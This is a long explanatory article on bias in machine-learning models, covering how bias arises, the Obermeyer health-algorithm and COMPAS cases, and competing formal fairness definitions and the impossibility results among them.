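# Bias in machine-learning systems: defining it, detecting it, and explaining it to regulators and affected people

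## What bias in a model is and where it comes from

Bias in a machine-learning model is a systematic error or imbalance in its output. In public debate, the word usually refers to a model that treats one group of people worse than another. Lenders use machine-learning models to decide who gets credit, employers to sort applicants, landlords to screen tenants, and police forces to match faces. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may fall seriously ill. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive models built into their patient-record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

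Unequal treatment of this kind can arise without a prejudiced programmer. It can come from the records a model learns from, or from a reasonable-looking choice about what to predict. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular model is biased has to start by understanding how such a model works.

### From past cases to a decision

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases. A lender, for example, might have files on 50,000 old loans. Each file contains inputs, such as the borrower's income, existing debts, years in their current job and postcode. It also contains a label, which is the outcome the lender wants to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. During training, software tries weights for the inputs, compares the formula's output with the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The lender then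 applies the finished formula to new applicants, whose outcomes it doesn't yet know.

The formula gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, which rises with the predicted chance of repayment. The lender then picks a threshold, the minimum score needed to get a loan. With a threshold of 60, an applicant who scores 61 gets the loan and one who scores 59 does not, although their scores are almost the same. A higher threshold means fewer defaults but also fewer customers, so choosing it is a business decision that the lender cannot make from data alone.

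The software fits a model to whichever column of the data the lender supplies as the label, and nothing in this procedure defines a good borrower. If that column differs from what the lender cares about, the model can fit it very well and still lead to poor decisions.

### Three meanings of one word

To a statistician, bias is consistent error in one direction. *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the American Academy of Actuaries, uses the example of the *Literary Digest* poll before the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine drew its sample from subscriber lists and telephone directories when telephones were a luxury. Its poll gave Alfred Landon 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. More responses from the same lists would not have corrected the error, because the lists over-represented wealthier people.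 Statistical bias need not involve any comparison between groups. For example, a model that overstates every borrower's chance of repayment by five percentage points is statistically biased.

A disparity is any measured difference between groups in a model's outputs or errors, whatever its cause. If the lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, that is a disparity, but the two percentages alone don't explain it. Researchers have proposed many formal measures of disparity, some of which conflict. Even a model with no statistical bias can produce a disparity. If one group has lower incomes and more defaults, accurate scores will differ between the groups.

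Discrimination is a legal conclusion. It concerns protected groups, people who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes the two main theories of discrimination in US law, along with 15 enforcement actions over algorithms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. In a near-textbook example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, accused the tutoring company iTutor of using recruiting software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification, and a claimant need not prove intent.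 Rental applicants in Massachusetts relied on this theory against SafeRent Solutions, alleging that its tenant-screening program disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, including people with housing vouchers. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

European law draws a similar distinction. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives apply both concepts to further grounds, including sex, age and disability. The European categories are close to the American ones but not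 identical, since a European claimant can establish direct discrimination without proving intent to discriminate.

Chien and colleagues observe that machine-learning papers tend to equate disparate treatment with the presence of a protected variable in the data, and disparate impact with any unequal outcome. This definition of disparate impact leaves out whether the outcome is justified, which is the subject of much of the legal argument. The lender with approval rates of 60% and 50% clearly has a disparity, but whether it has broken the law depends on why it uses the model, what else it could have used, and the jurisdiction. Jurisdiction matters even more now that US federal agencies are withdrawing from disparate impact.

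### How bias gets into a model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology depicts the origins of bias as an iceberg, with statistical bias above the waterline, human bias in judgement just below it, and systemic bias, which is built into the practices of institutions, at the bottom. Ruzicka and colleagues take this to mean that the deeper the bias lies, the harder it is to see and correct. The layers mix in a working model, so it is more useful to follow the steps of building and using it.

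A lender without a good record of repayments might instead train a model on its loan officers' past approvals. For decades, US housing lenders practised redlining, refusing loans to whole inner-city districts, often with mainly Black residents, regardless of the individual borrower's finances. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed such refusals when they were racially motivated. A model trained on files from the redlining period would learn to refuse the same districts, and it would score well in testing because its accuracy would be measured by how often it agreed with the officers.

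A label can also measure the wrong thing even when it doesn't record anyone's decision about the person. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations checking their own systems, separates the ideal target, which the model ought to predict, from the actual target, the variable it does predict. No criminal-justice database has a column for criminality, so builders use arrests or convictions, and arrests depend on where the police look. Financial databases likewise have no column for creditworthiness, but many have one for income. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues call the resulting error label choice bias and rank it as the most common mechanism they have seen. They base that ranking on their work with dozens of organisations, mostly in health care, not on a count across industries.

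Other models have the right target but predict it poorly for some people, often because the training data included too few of them. Training usually minimises the average error over all cases. Suppose 95% of the lender's files come from one group and 5% from another. If a change to the formula cuts the large group's error by 1 point and raises the small group's by 10, the average error still falls by 0.45 points (0.95 minus 0.5), so the software keeps the change. The playbook's example is the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. It performed poorly in Black patients, probably because its makers had calibrated it mainly on White ones.

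Bias can also enter through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic. Loftus, Russell, Kusner and Silva point out in a 2018 paper, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that an address often makes it easy to predict someone's race fairly accurately, and that a person's choice of words may reveal gender or upbringing. Some proxies are harder to spot. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke-prediction model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of them has much to do with strokes, but they mark people who use a lot of health care. The model may therefore work less well for people who rarely see a doctor, and access to doctors differs between groups.

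Even a model that passed its tests can produce a new disparity when its owner changes how it is used. Suppose the lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. At the threshold of 60, it approves 600 from the first group and 540 from the second. When money gets tight, it raises the threshold to 75 and approves 300 and 180. The second group's approvals have fallen from 90% of the first group's to 60%, although the model has not changed. Moving a model to a different population or purpose carries a similar risk, which scholars call the portability trap.

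*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. The review also describes a later outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. These figures measure overall performance and do not compare groups, but they show how a failure can stay hidden, since clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot see the pattern.

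Finally, a model's decisions shape the data its successor learns from. Applicants the lender refuses never get the chance to repay, so a model that is wrongly harsh on one group produces no evidence of its mistake. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported a related worry about a hospital algorithm that flagged people for extra treatment if they already tended to spend more on care. The researchers inferred that this probably widened an existing racial gap, but they did not track the effect over time.

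### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not work

Removing race or sex from the data before training, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails mainly because other variables act as proxies. If most people in one postcode belong to one racial group and most people in the next belong to another, a weight on postcode can have nearly the same effect as a weight on race. Several weak proxies together can stand in for race better than one strong proxy. Ruzicka and colleagues note that algorithms have discriminated by proxy even when no protected variable was among their inputs and nobody intended to discriminate. The definition used by the National Council of Insurance Legislators would exclude such cases because it limits proxy discrimination to the intentional substitution of a neutral factor.

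Removing the proxies too is hard, as Kusner and Loftus explain in a 2020 article in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint. In Kusner and Loftus's example, an algorithm for parole decisions leaves out ethnic origin but keeps the number of previous offences, which is itself affected by past policing and plea bargaining. Most useful inputs have a similar history, so the builder must either discard nearly all of them or keep data known to be skewed.

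Removing race from a model's inputs can even make bias worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two versions of a disease-risk model, one with race as an input and one without. The records understated family history of disease to different degrees in different racial groups, and the model without race could not correct for the difference. It underpredicted risk for Black participants, who made up 66.1% of the people it placed in the higher-risk half, compared with 74.4% when race was included.

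This result does not justify adding race to every model. Earlier work had raised the opposite concern, that race adjustments could move Black patients into lower risk categories, so that they miss out on screening. Legal scholars also disagree about whether a race-aware system is itself disparate treatment. But a model that does not use race can still produce different results for different racial groups, and an organisation that deletes race from all its data can no longer check whether it does.

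### The algorithm that used cost to stand for need

The best-known case of a wrong label appeared in *Science* in October 2019. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for high-risk care management. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and places are scarce. By industry estimates, similar tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the product's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records, a level of access that outsiders seldom get.

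The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. Each year the algorithm took in a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. Race was not an input. The health system automatically marked patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

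The authors' test follows from what a score is for. If two patients have the same score, they should on average be equally sick, whatever their race. In symbols, with R for the score, Y for the patient's actual health, and B and W for Black and White patients, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where E stands for the average. The algorithm failed this test. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs agreed. At equal scores Black patients had higher blood pressure, by 5.7 mmHg, and more severe diabetes, as well as worse kidney function and anaemia.

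The gap nearly disappeared when Obermeyer and colleagues used cost instead of health as the outcome Y. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm's label was total medical spending, which it predicted about equally well for both groups. The bias arose because spending reflected sickness differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to interactions between doctors and patients, including lower trust in medicine among Black patients. Their data could not show how much each cause contributed.

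The algorithm selected too few Black patients for how sick they were, even though selection rates alone would suggest it favoured them. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those marked automatically for the programme, but they had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, against 1.2 for White patients. To estimate the result of treating equally sick patients equally, a simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on using a count of chronic conditions to measure health, and it applies to one hospital.

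The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. They fitted each model on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The table shows who and what fell within the top 3% of scores.

| Label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
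| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of patients who were Black nearly doubled from the first row to the last. None of the models used race as an input, so leaving race out had not prevented the bias, and changing the label reduced it without adding race back. The change also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, since the model trained on the health label captured 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for the one trained on the cost label.

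Human review did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score would have given 26.9%.

The researchers approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, which is strong evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

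People still disagree about whether the original product was "biased", partly because they disagree about its purpose. Omar's law review article *Unabashed Bias* records that the manufacturer publicly defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure that underserved patients got effective care. The industry also normally judged such algorithms by how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries had done for ten widely used ones. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise attributes the fault to a mismatch between target and proxy rather than to model bias as usually understood, and warns that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model. The defence holds for a budget forecast but is much weaker for a tool that hospitals used to allocate nursing care, because the people who lost places were sick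 and the cost label hid this.

In 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of Optum, which made the algorithm, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later applied a method called AEquity to the same three labels and found that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased one. People still have to propose the labels that the method compares. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer and hospital should have used claims linked to clinical records to check, before launch, what predicted cost measures and for whom. It adds that a hospital should keep comparing enrolment with need after launch, because trust, language and ease of contact affect who takes up a place.

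Hospitals' checks for bias in predictive models have become more common. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 74% of hospitals with such models had evaluated at least some of them for bias in 2024, and 57% had evaluated all or most, up from 44% in 2023. Another 21% did not know. The figures are self-reported, and about half of the invited hospitals responded. Hospitals may also count very different checks as evaluating for bias. Obermeyer and colleagues warn in their playbook that routine tests of the 2019 algorithm would have shown it predicting cost accurately for Black and White patients alike.

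## Choosing a definition of fairness

Two people can check the same model for bias and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake. With a lending model, one might compare how often each group gets a loan, and the other how often the model turns away people in each group who would have repaid. Researchers have turned these and many other comparisons into formulas. A model usually can't satisfy all of them, so someone has to choose, based on what the decision does to people and how reliable the recorded outcomes are.

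### One lender, two groups

Suppose the lender's model scores 1,400 new applicants. Group A has 1,000, of whom 800 would repay a loan, and group B has 400, of whom 240 would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here repayment, so A's base rate is 80% and B's is 60%. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but we know here because the example is invented. The model approves 800 applicants from A and 240 from B.

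| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who would repay | 720 | 216 |
| Loans to people who would default | 80 | 24 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 80 | 24 |
| Refusals of people who would default | 120 | 136 |
| Approval rate among all applicants (selection rate) | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay (true positive rate, TPR) | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate among those who would default (false positive rate, FPR) | 40% | 15% |
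| Share of loans that turn out good (positive predictive value, PPV) | 90% | 90% |

The groups match exactly on two of the four rates and differ widely on the other two, so a critic and a defender of this model could each support their case with accurate figures.

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in every group:

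P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

D = 1 means approval, and the vertical bar means "among". The lender fails because it approves 80% of A and 60% of B. B's approval rate is 0.75 times A's, which is also below the 0.8 threshold of the US four-fifths rule.

An auditor can apply this definition without knowing who would have repaid, so it can be used from the first day of a model's use, and a badly chosen outcome cannot distort it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportionate numbers, but hard to justify for predicting crime. It also makes sense for deciding who sees a job advertisement, since showing one to an unsuitable person does little harm.

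Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. Second, the definition rules out a perfect model. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 80% of A and 60% of B, which violates demographic parity.

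To approve 80% of B, the lender would have to make 320 loans instead of 240. Only 24 of the people it now refuses would repay, so at least 56 of the 80 new loans would go to people who default. The share of good loans in B would drop from 90% to at most 75%. If each good loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $5,000, the lender's $96,000 profit on B would become a loss of at least $160,000. The lender could instead cut A's approval rate to 60%, but then it would refuse 200 people it now approves, at least 120 of whom would have repaid.

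Equalising approval rates can also harm borrowers. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes simulations by Liu and colleagues in which a lender did this, and the disadvantaged group received many loans that its members could not afford. In a substantial number of runs, the damage from defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access to credit. These simulated results depend on how much harm a default does, but they are a good reason not to treat a higher approval rate as a benefit in itself.

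### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing people who turn out alike. Write Y = 1 for someone who would repay and Y = 0 for someone who would default. Equalized odds requires

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in each group. Equal opportunity is a weaker form that applies only to y = 1, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The lender approves 90% of the people who would repay in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. It doesn't satisfy equalized odds, because it approves 40% of A's future defaulters and 15% of B's.

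A perfect model always passes both tests, so they avoid one of the objections to demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also argue that these definitions improve incentives. If a lender predicts poorly for a small group, it has to accept worse results overall or collect better data, because it cannot refuse that group's good borrowers more often than other good borrowers.

The weaker form fits lending better. The lender could satisfy equalized odds by approving 64 of B's 160 future defaulters instead of 24, which would raise B's false positive rate to 40% but add 40 bad loans and no good ones. It is also unclear which group the existing gap favours. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the usual error measures implicitly treat a favourable decision as equally beneficial whatever the person's outcome. Someone who borrows and defaults may end up worse off than someone the lender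 refused, in which case A's higher false positive rate harms A. The paper describes an alternative in which the analyst first assigns a benefit or harm to each combination of decision and outcome.

A deeper problem with comparing error rates is that they depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the lender treats people. Most applicants in A look like safe borrowers, so even A's future defaulters often score above the threshold. B's scores are generally lower, so fewer of its future defaulters score above it. A lender with accurate scores and one threshold for everybody would therefore still have unequal error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality and generally favors estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then applying the same threshold to all. *Fairness in machine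 learning* (Long, 2020) goes further and argues that equality of false positive rates does not indicate anything about fairness.

That conclusion is too strong for some decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of detention, where a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended. If this happens far more often to innocent people in one group, that group is harmed even when the disparity comes from differences in how risk is distributed within each group. Unequal error rates are therefore good evidence of who is harmed by mistakes, even though they are weak evidence that someone set an unfair threshold.

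### Equal meaning of scores

Calibration turns the comparison around. It starts with people who have the same score and asks whether their outcomes match:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s

If 70% of A's applicants with a score of 65 repay, then 70% of B's applicants with that score should repay too. Obermeyer and colleagues used this test on the hospital algorithm, with health as the outcome. Predictive parity is the corresponding requirement for decisions:

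P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

The lender satisfies predictive parity because 90% of its loans are repaid in both groups. But of the people it refuses, 40% in A would have repaid (80 of 200), compared with 15% in B (24 of 160). Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If A's approved applicants mostly score 95 and B's mostly score 65, a larger share of A's loans will be repaid, even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups.

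Calibration matters most when a person reads the score and then decides. A doctor who uses one cut-off for everyone needs a predicted risk of 20% to mean 20% for each patient. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) notes that if a score is not calibrated for each group, its user has an incentive to treat people differently by group, because group membership then carries extra information. Calibration may require the model to use a protected characteristic. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a future violent crime, so a gender-neutral score can overstate their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools for this reason.

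But a lender can still discriminate with a calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Suppose that 55% of applicants in each racial group in one district would repay. Everyone there gets a score of 55, which is calibrated, and with a threshold of 60 the bank refuses them all, including the majority who would have repaid. If most of the district's residents belong to a minority, the bank has brought back redlining with a calibrated score. An auditor who relies on calibration therefore also has to check what information the builder left out.

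### Comparing individuals

All the definitions so far compare averages, and an average can hide unfairness to particular people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, instead require similar treatment of similar individuals. For any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the model's probability of each possible decision for person x. D denotes a distance here, not a decision, and measures the gap between two people's probabilities. On the right, d(x, y) is how much the two people differ for the purpose at hand, from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). If two applicants differ by 0.05, their probabilities of getting a loan may differ by at most 5 percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because it gives opposite decisions to people with almost the same score. To comply, the model would need some randomness near the threshold.

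This definition catches abuses that group figures miss, such as a firm that deliberately does business with the wrong members of a protected group to make its percentages look right. The difficulty is in choosing d. Somebody must decide whether two applicants with equal incomes but different job histories are similar, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about that decision too. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the measure is among the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The approach is most practical where rules already specify which facts matter, such as the rules on eligibility for a benefit.

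Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with an imagined version of the same person. The decision should be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another group:

P(D<sub>A</sub> = 1 | x, g) = P(D<sub>B</sub> = 1 | x, g)

D<sub>A</sub> is the decision the model would make if the person had belonged to group A, D<sub>B</sub> is the decision if they had belonged to group B, and x and g are the person's actual data and group. Race may have affected other entries in the data, so changing only the entry for race is not enough. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what, uses the person's data to infer background factors that race did not cause, changes the group, and works out how the rest of the data would have changed.

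"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer prices by colour and leaves race out of its model, it overcharges members of that group. In a simple linear model, adding race to the inputs solves the problem, because the model can then separate the preference for red associated with race from the preference associated with aggression.

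This definition suits an individual's complaint, which is often a question about cause, such as "Would I have got the job if I were a man?" The answer is reliable only if the causal diagram is right, and data alone rarely settle which diagram is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what counts as close to the real one. The woman in this example could be imagined as a man with the same career, or as a man who grew up under different expectations. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the definition largely reduces to equal selection rates. If so, a lender that adopted it would face much the same drawbacks as one that equalised approval rates directly.

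### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The lender's four rates are connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The lender makes TPR × p × N good loans and FPR × (1 − p) × N bad ones. PPV is the share of loans that are good, so the number of bad loans per good loan is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

FPR × (1 − p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × p

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

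FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40 for group A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.15 for group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the first factor, the odds that an applicant would repay. The lender cannot change those odds by moving a threshold.

Chouldechova derived this formula for scores that predict reoffending. It shows that if base rates differ and PPV is equal, the two kinds of error rate cannot both be equal, except in extreme cases such as a lender that makes no bad loans. Suppose the lender improved its model for A until it approved only 15% of A's future defaulters, while still approving 90% of those who would repay. Both error rates would then match B's. But A would have 720 good loans and 30 bad ones, so 96% of its loans would be good, compared with 90% of B's, and predictive parity would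 fail.

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups but p differs, the selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, so the model would have to approve defaulters at the same rate as good borrowers. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work has shown that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

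Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result about scores, with no threshold involved. They set out three conditions. Within each group, a score of 70% should mean that 70% of people with that score have the outcome. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. Call these two averages x and y. If scores mean what they say, a group's average score equals its base rate:

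p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

For A this becomes y = 4(1 − x), and for B y = 1.5(1 − x). Both can be true only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the model gives everyone who would repay a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the result also applies to human decision-makers, and that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

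How large the conflict is depends on the model. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, assume a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole and show that

imbalance in scores + miscalibration = mean squared error × (difference in group share)

The terms on the left are weighted sums of the departures from the three conditions. For the lender, B makes up 23% of the people who would repay (240 of 1,040) and 44% of those who would default (160 of 360), a difference of 21 points. Halving the model's squared error would halve the total on the left. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that lowers accuracy adds to the total. Because the terms can be positive or negative, large departures in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total does not prove that a model is fair.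 But the result undermines the common idea that a lender must give up accuracy to be fair.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies people. Chouldechova's formula still holds, so outside the extreme cases this can happen only if the groups' base rates have become equal. The result may interest someone designing a policy, but it is less relevant to an auditor, who works with outcomes that have already happened.

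### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known real example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They kept only those scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, and treated any score above 4 as higher risk.

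A positive result here is bad for the person, unlike in lending. A false positive is someone the tool rated higher risk who did not reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number with two years of records | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
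| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two error rates, while COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, relied on the last row. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding of bias, arguing that the reporters' statistics ignored the different base rates and that the tool was equally accurate for both groups. On the published counts, each side was right about the property it had chosen. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above. Given that parity and base rates of 51% and 39%, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable.

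By the formula, if PPV and true positive rates were equal, these base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the remainder arose because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of White ones. A single cut-off tends to produce such a gap even when the score is unbiased. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, with base rates of 50% and 30%, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives at every common threshold.

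ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the original analysis. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the ratio of Black to White defendants' false positive rates rose to three. They also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Comparing the scores of people with the same later outcome is close to comparing error rates again, so this adjustment does not settle the matter. The reporters were wrong to claim that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. By their own counts, 59% of White defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The statistic they cited, the likelihood ratio, measures how much a score changes the odds of reoffending, not the resulting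 odds.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) examines the subsets built to study reoffending within two years and reports an important error in ProPublica's data. The exact percentages may therefore be inaccurate, but the impossibility result does not depend on them. Calibration by race also does not guarantee calibration for other groups. In the same data, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

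Whether the unequal error rates are unjust depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants with high scores a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants then receive a longer average penalty than white defendants. The difference equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a high score added ten months, ProPublica's gap of 21 percentage points would mean about two extra months on average for Black defendants who do not reoffend. If a high score instead led to help with housing or drug treatment, the same gap would give Black defendants more of that help.

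### Can anyone trust the base rates?

Many critics question the base rates that the impossibility result takes as given. One complaint is that the records behind those rates are wrong, because arrests measure crime imperfectly. For minor offences such as drug use, arrests can overstate the risk that Black people pose. The COMPAS data also count a reoffender whom the police never caught as someone who did not reoffend. ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive parity both depend on these records.

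Suppose the lender records any late payment as a default, and 40 of the B applicants it refused would have paid in full, only a little late. B then has 280 good borrowers, not 240. The lender approved 216 of them, so its true positive rate for B is 77%, not 90%, and a model that had passed the test of equal opportunity now fails it. No fairness formula would have revealed this, because the formulas that use outcomes all take them from the same records. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest choosing outcomes that are less open to this kind of error, such as arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A test for equal selection rates doesn't use the recorded outcomes.

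The other complaint is that the records are accurate but reflect an unfair world. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. They propose basing decisions only on factors that race did not cause, which would make the conflict between the other definitions irrelevant. The lender would need a defensible causal diagram, and would still be lending to some applicants who cannot repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they see this as a policy decision that the popular formulas cannot settle, which seems right. A lender should correct a mismeasured base rate before it tests anything. If the gap in base rates is real, the lender has to decide openly how much of the cost of past injustice it will bear, and determine whether the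 law allows it to.

### What the formulas leave out of a legal case

Lawyers also object that none of the formulas above accounts for whether a requirement is necessary. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose high-school diploma requirement for promotion excluded many Black employees. The diploma had little to do with job performance, and the company's motive did not matter. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been lawful. The formulas also don't show whether an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity exists, which Chien and colleagues identify as one of the main questions that investigators need researchers to help answer.

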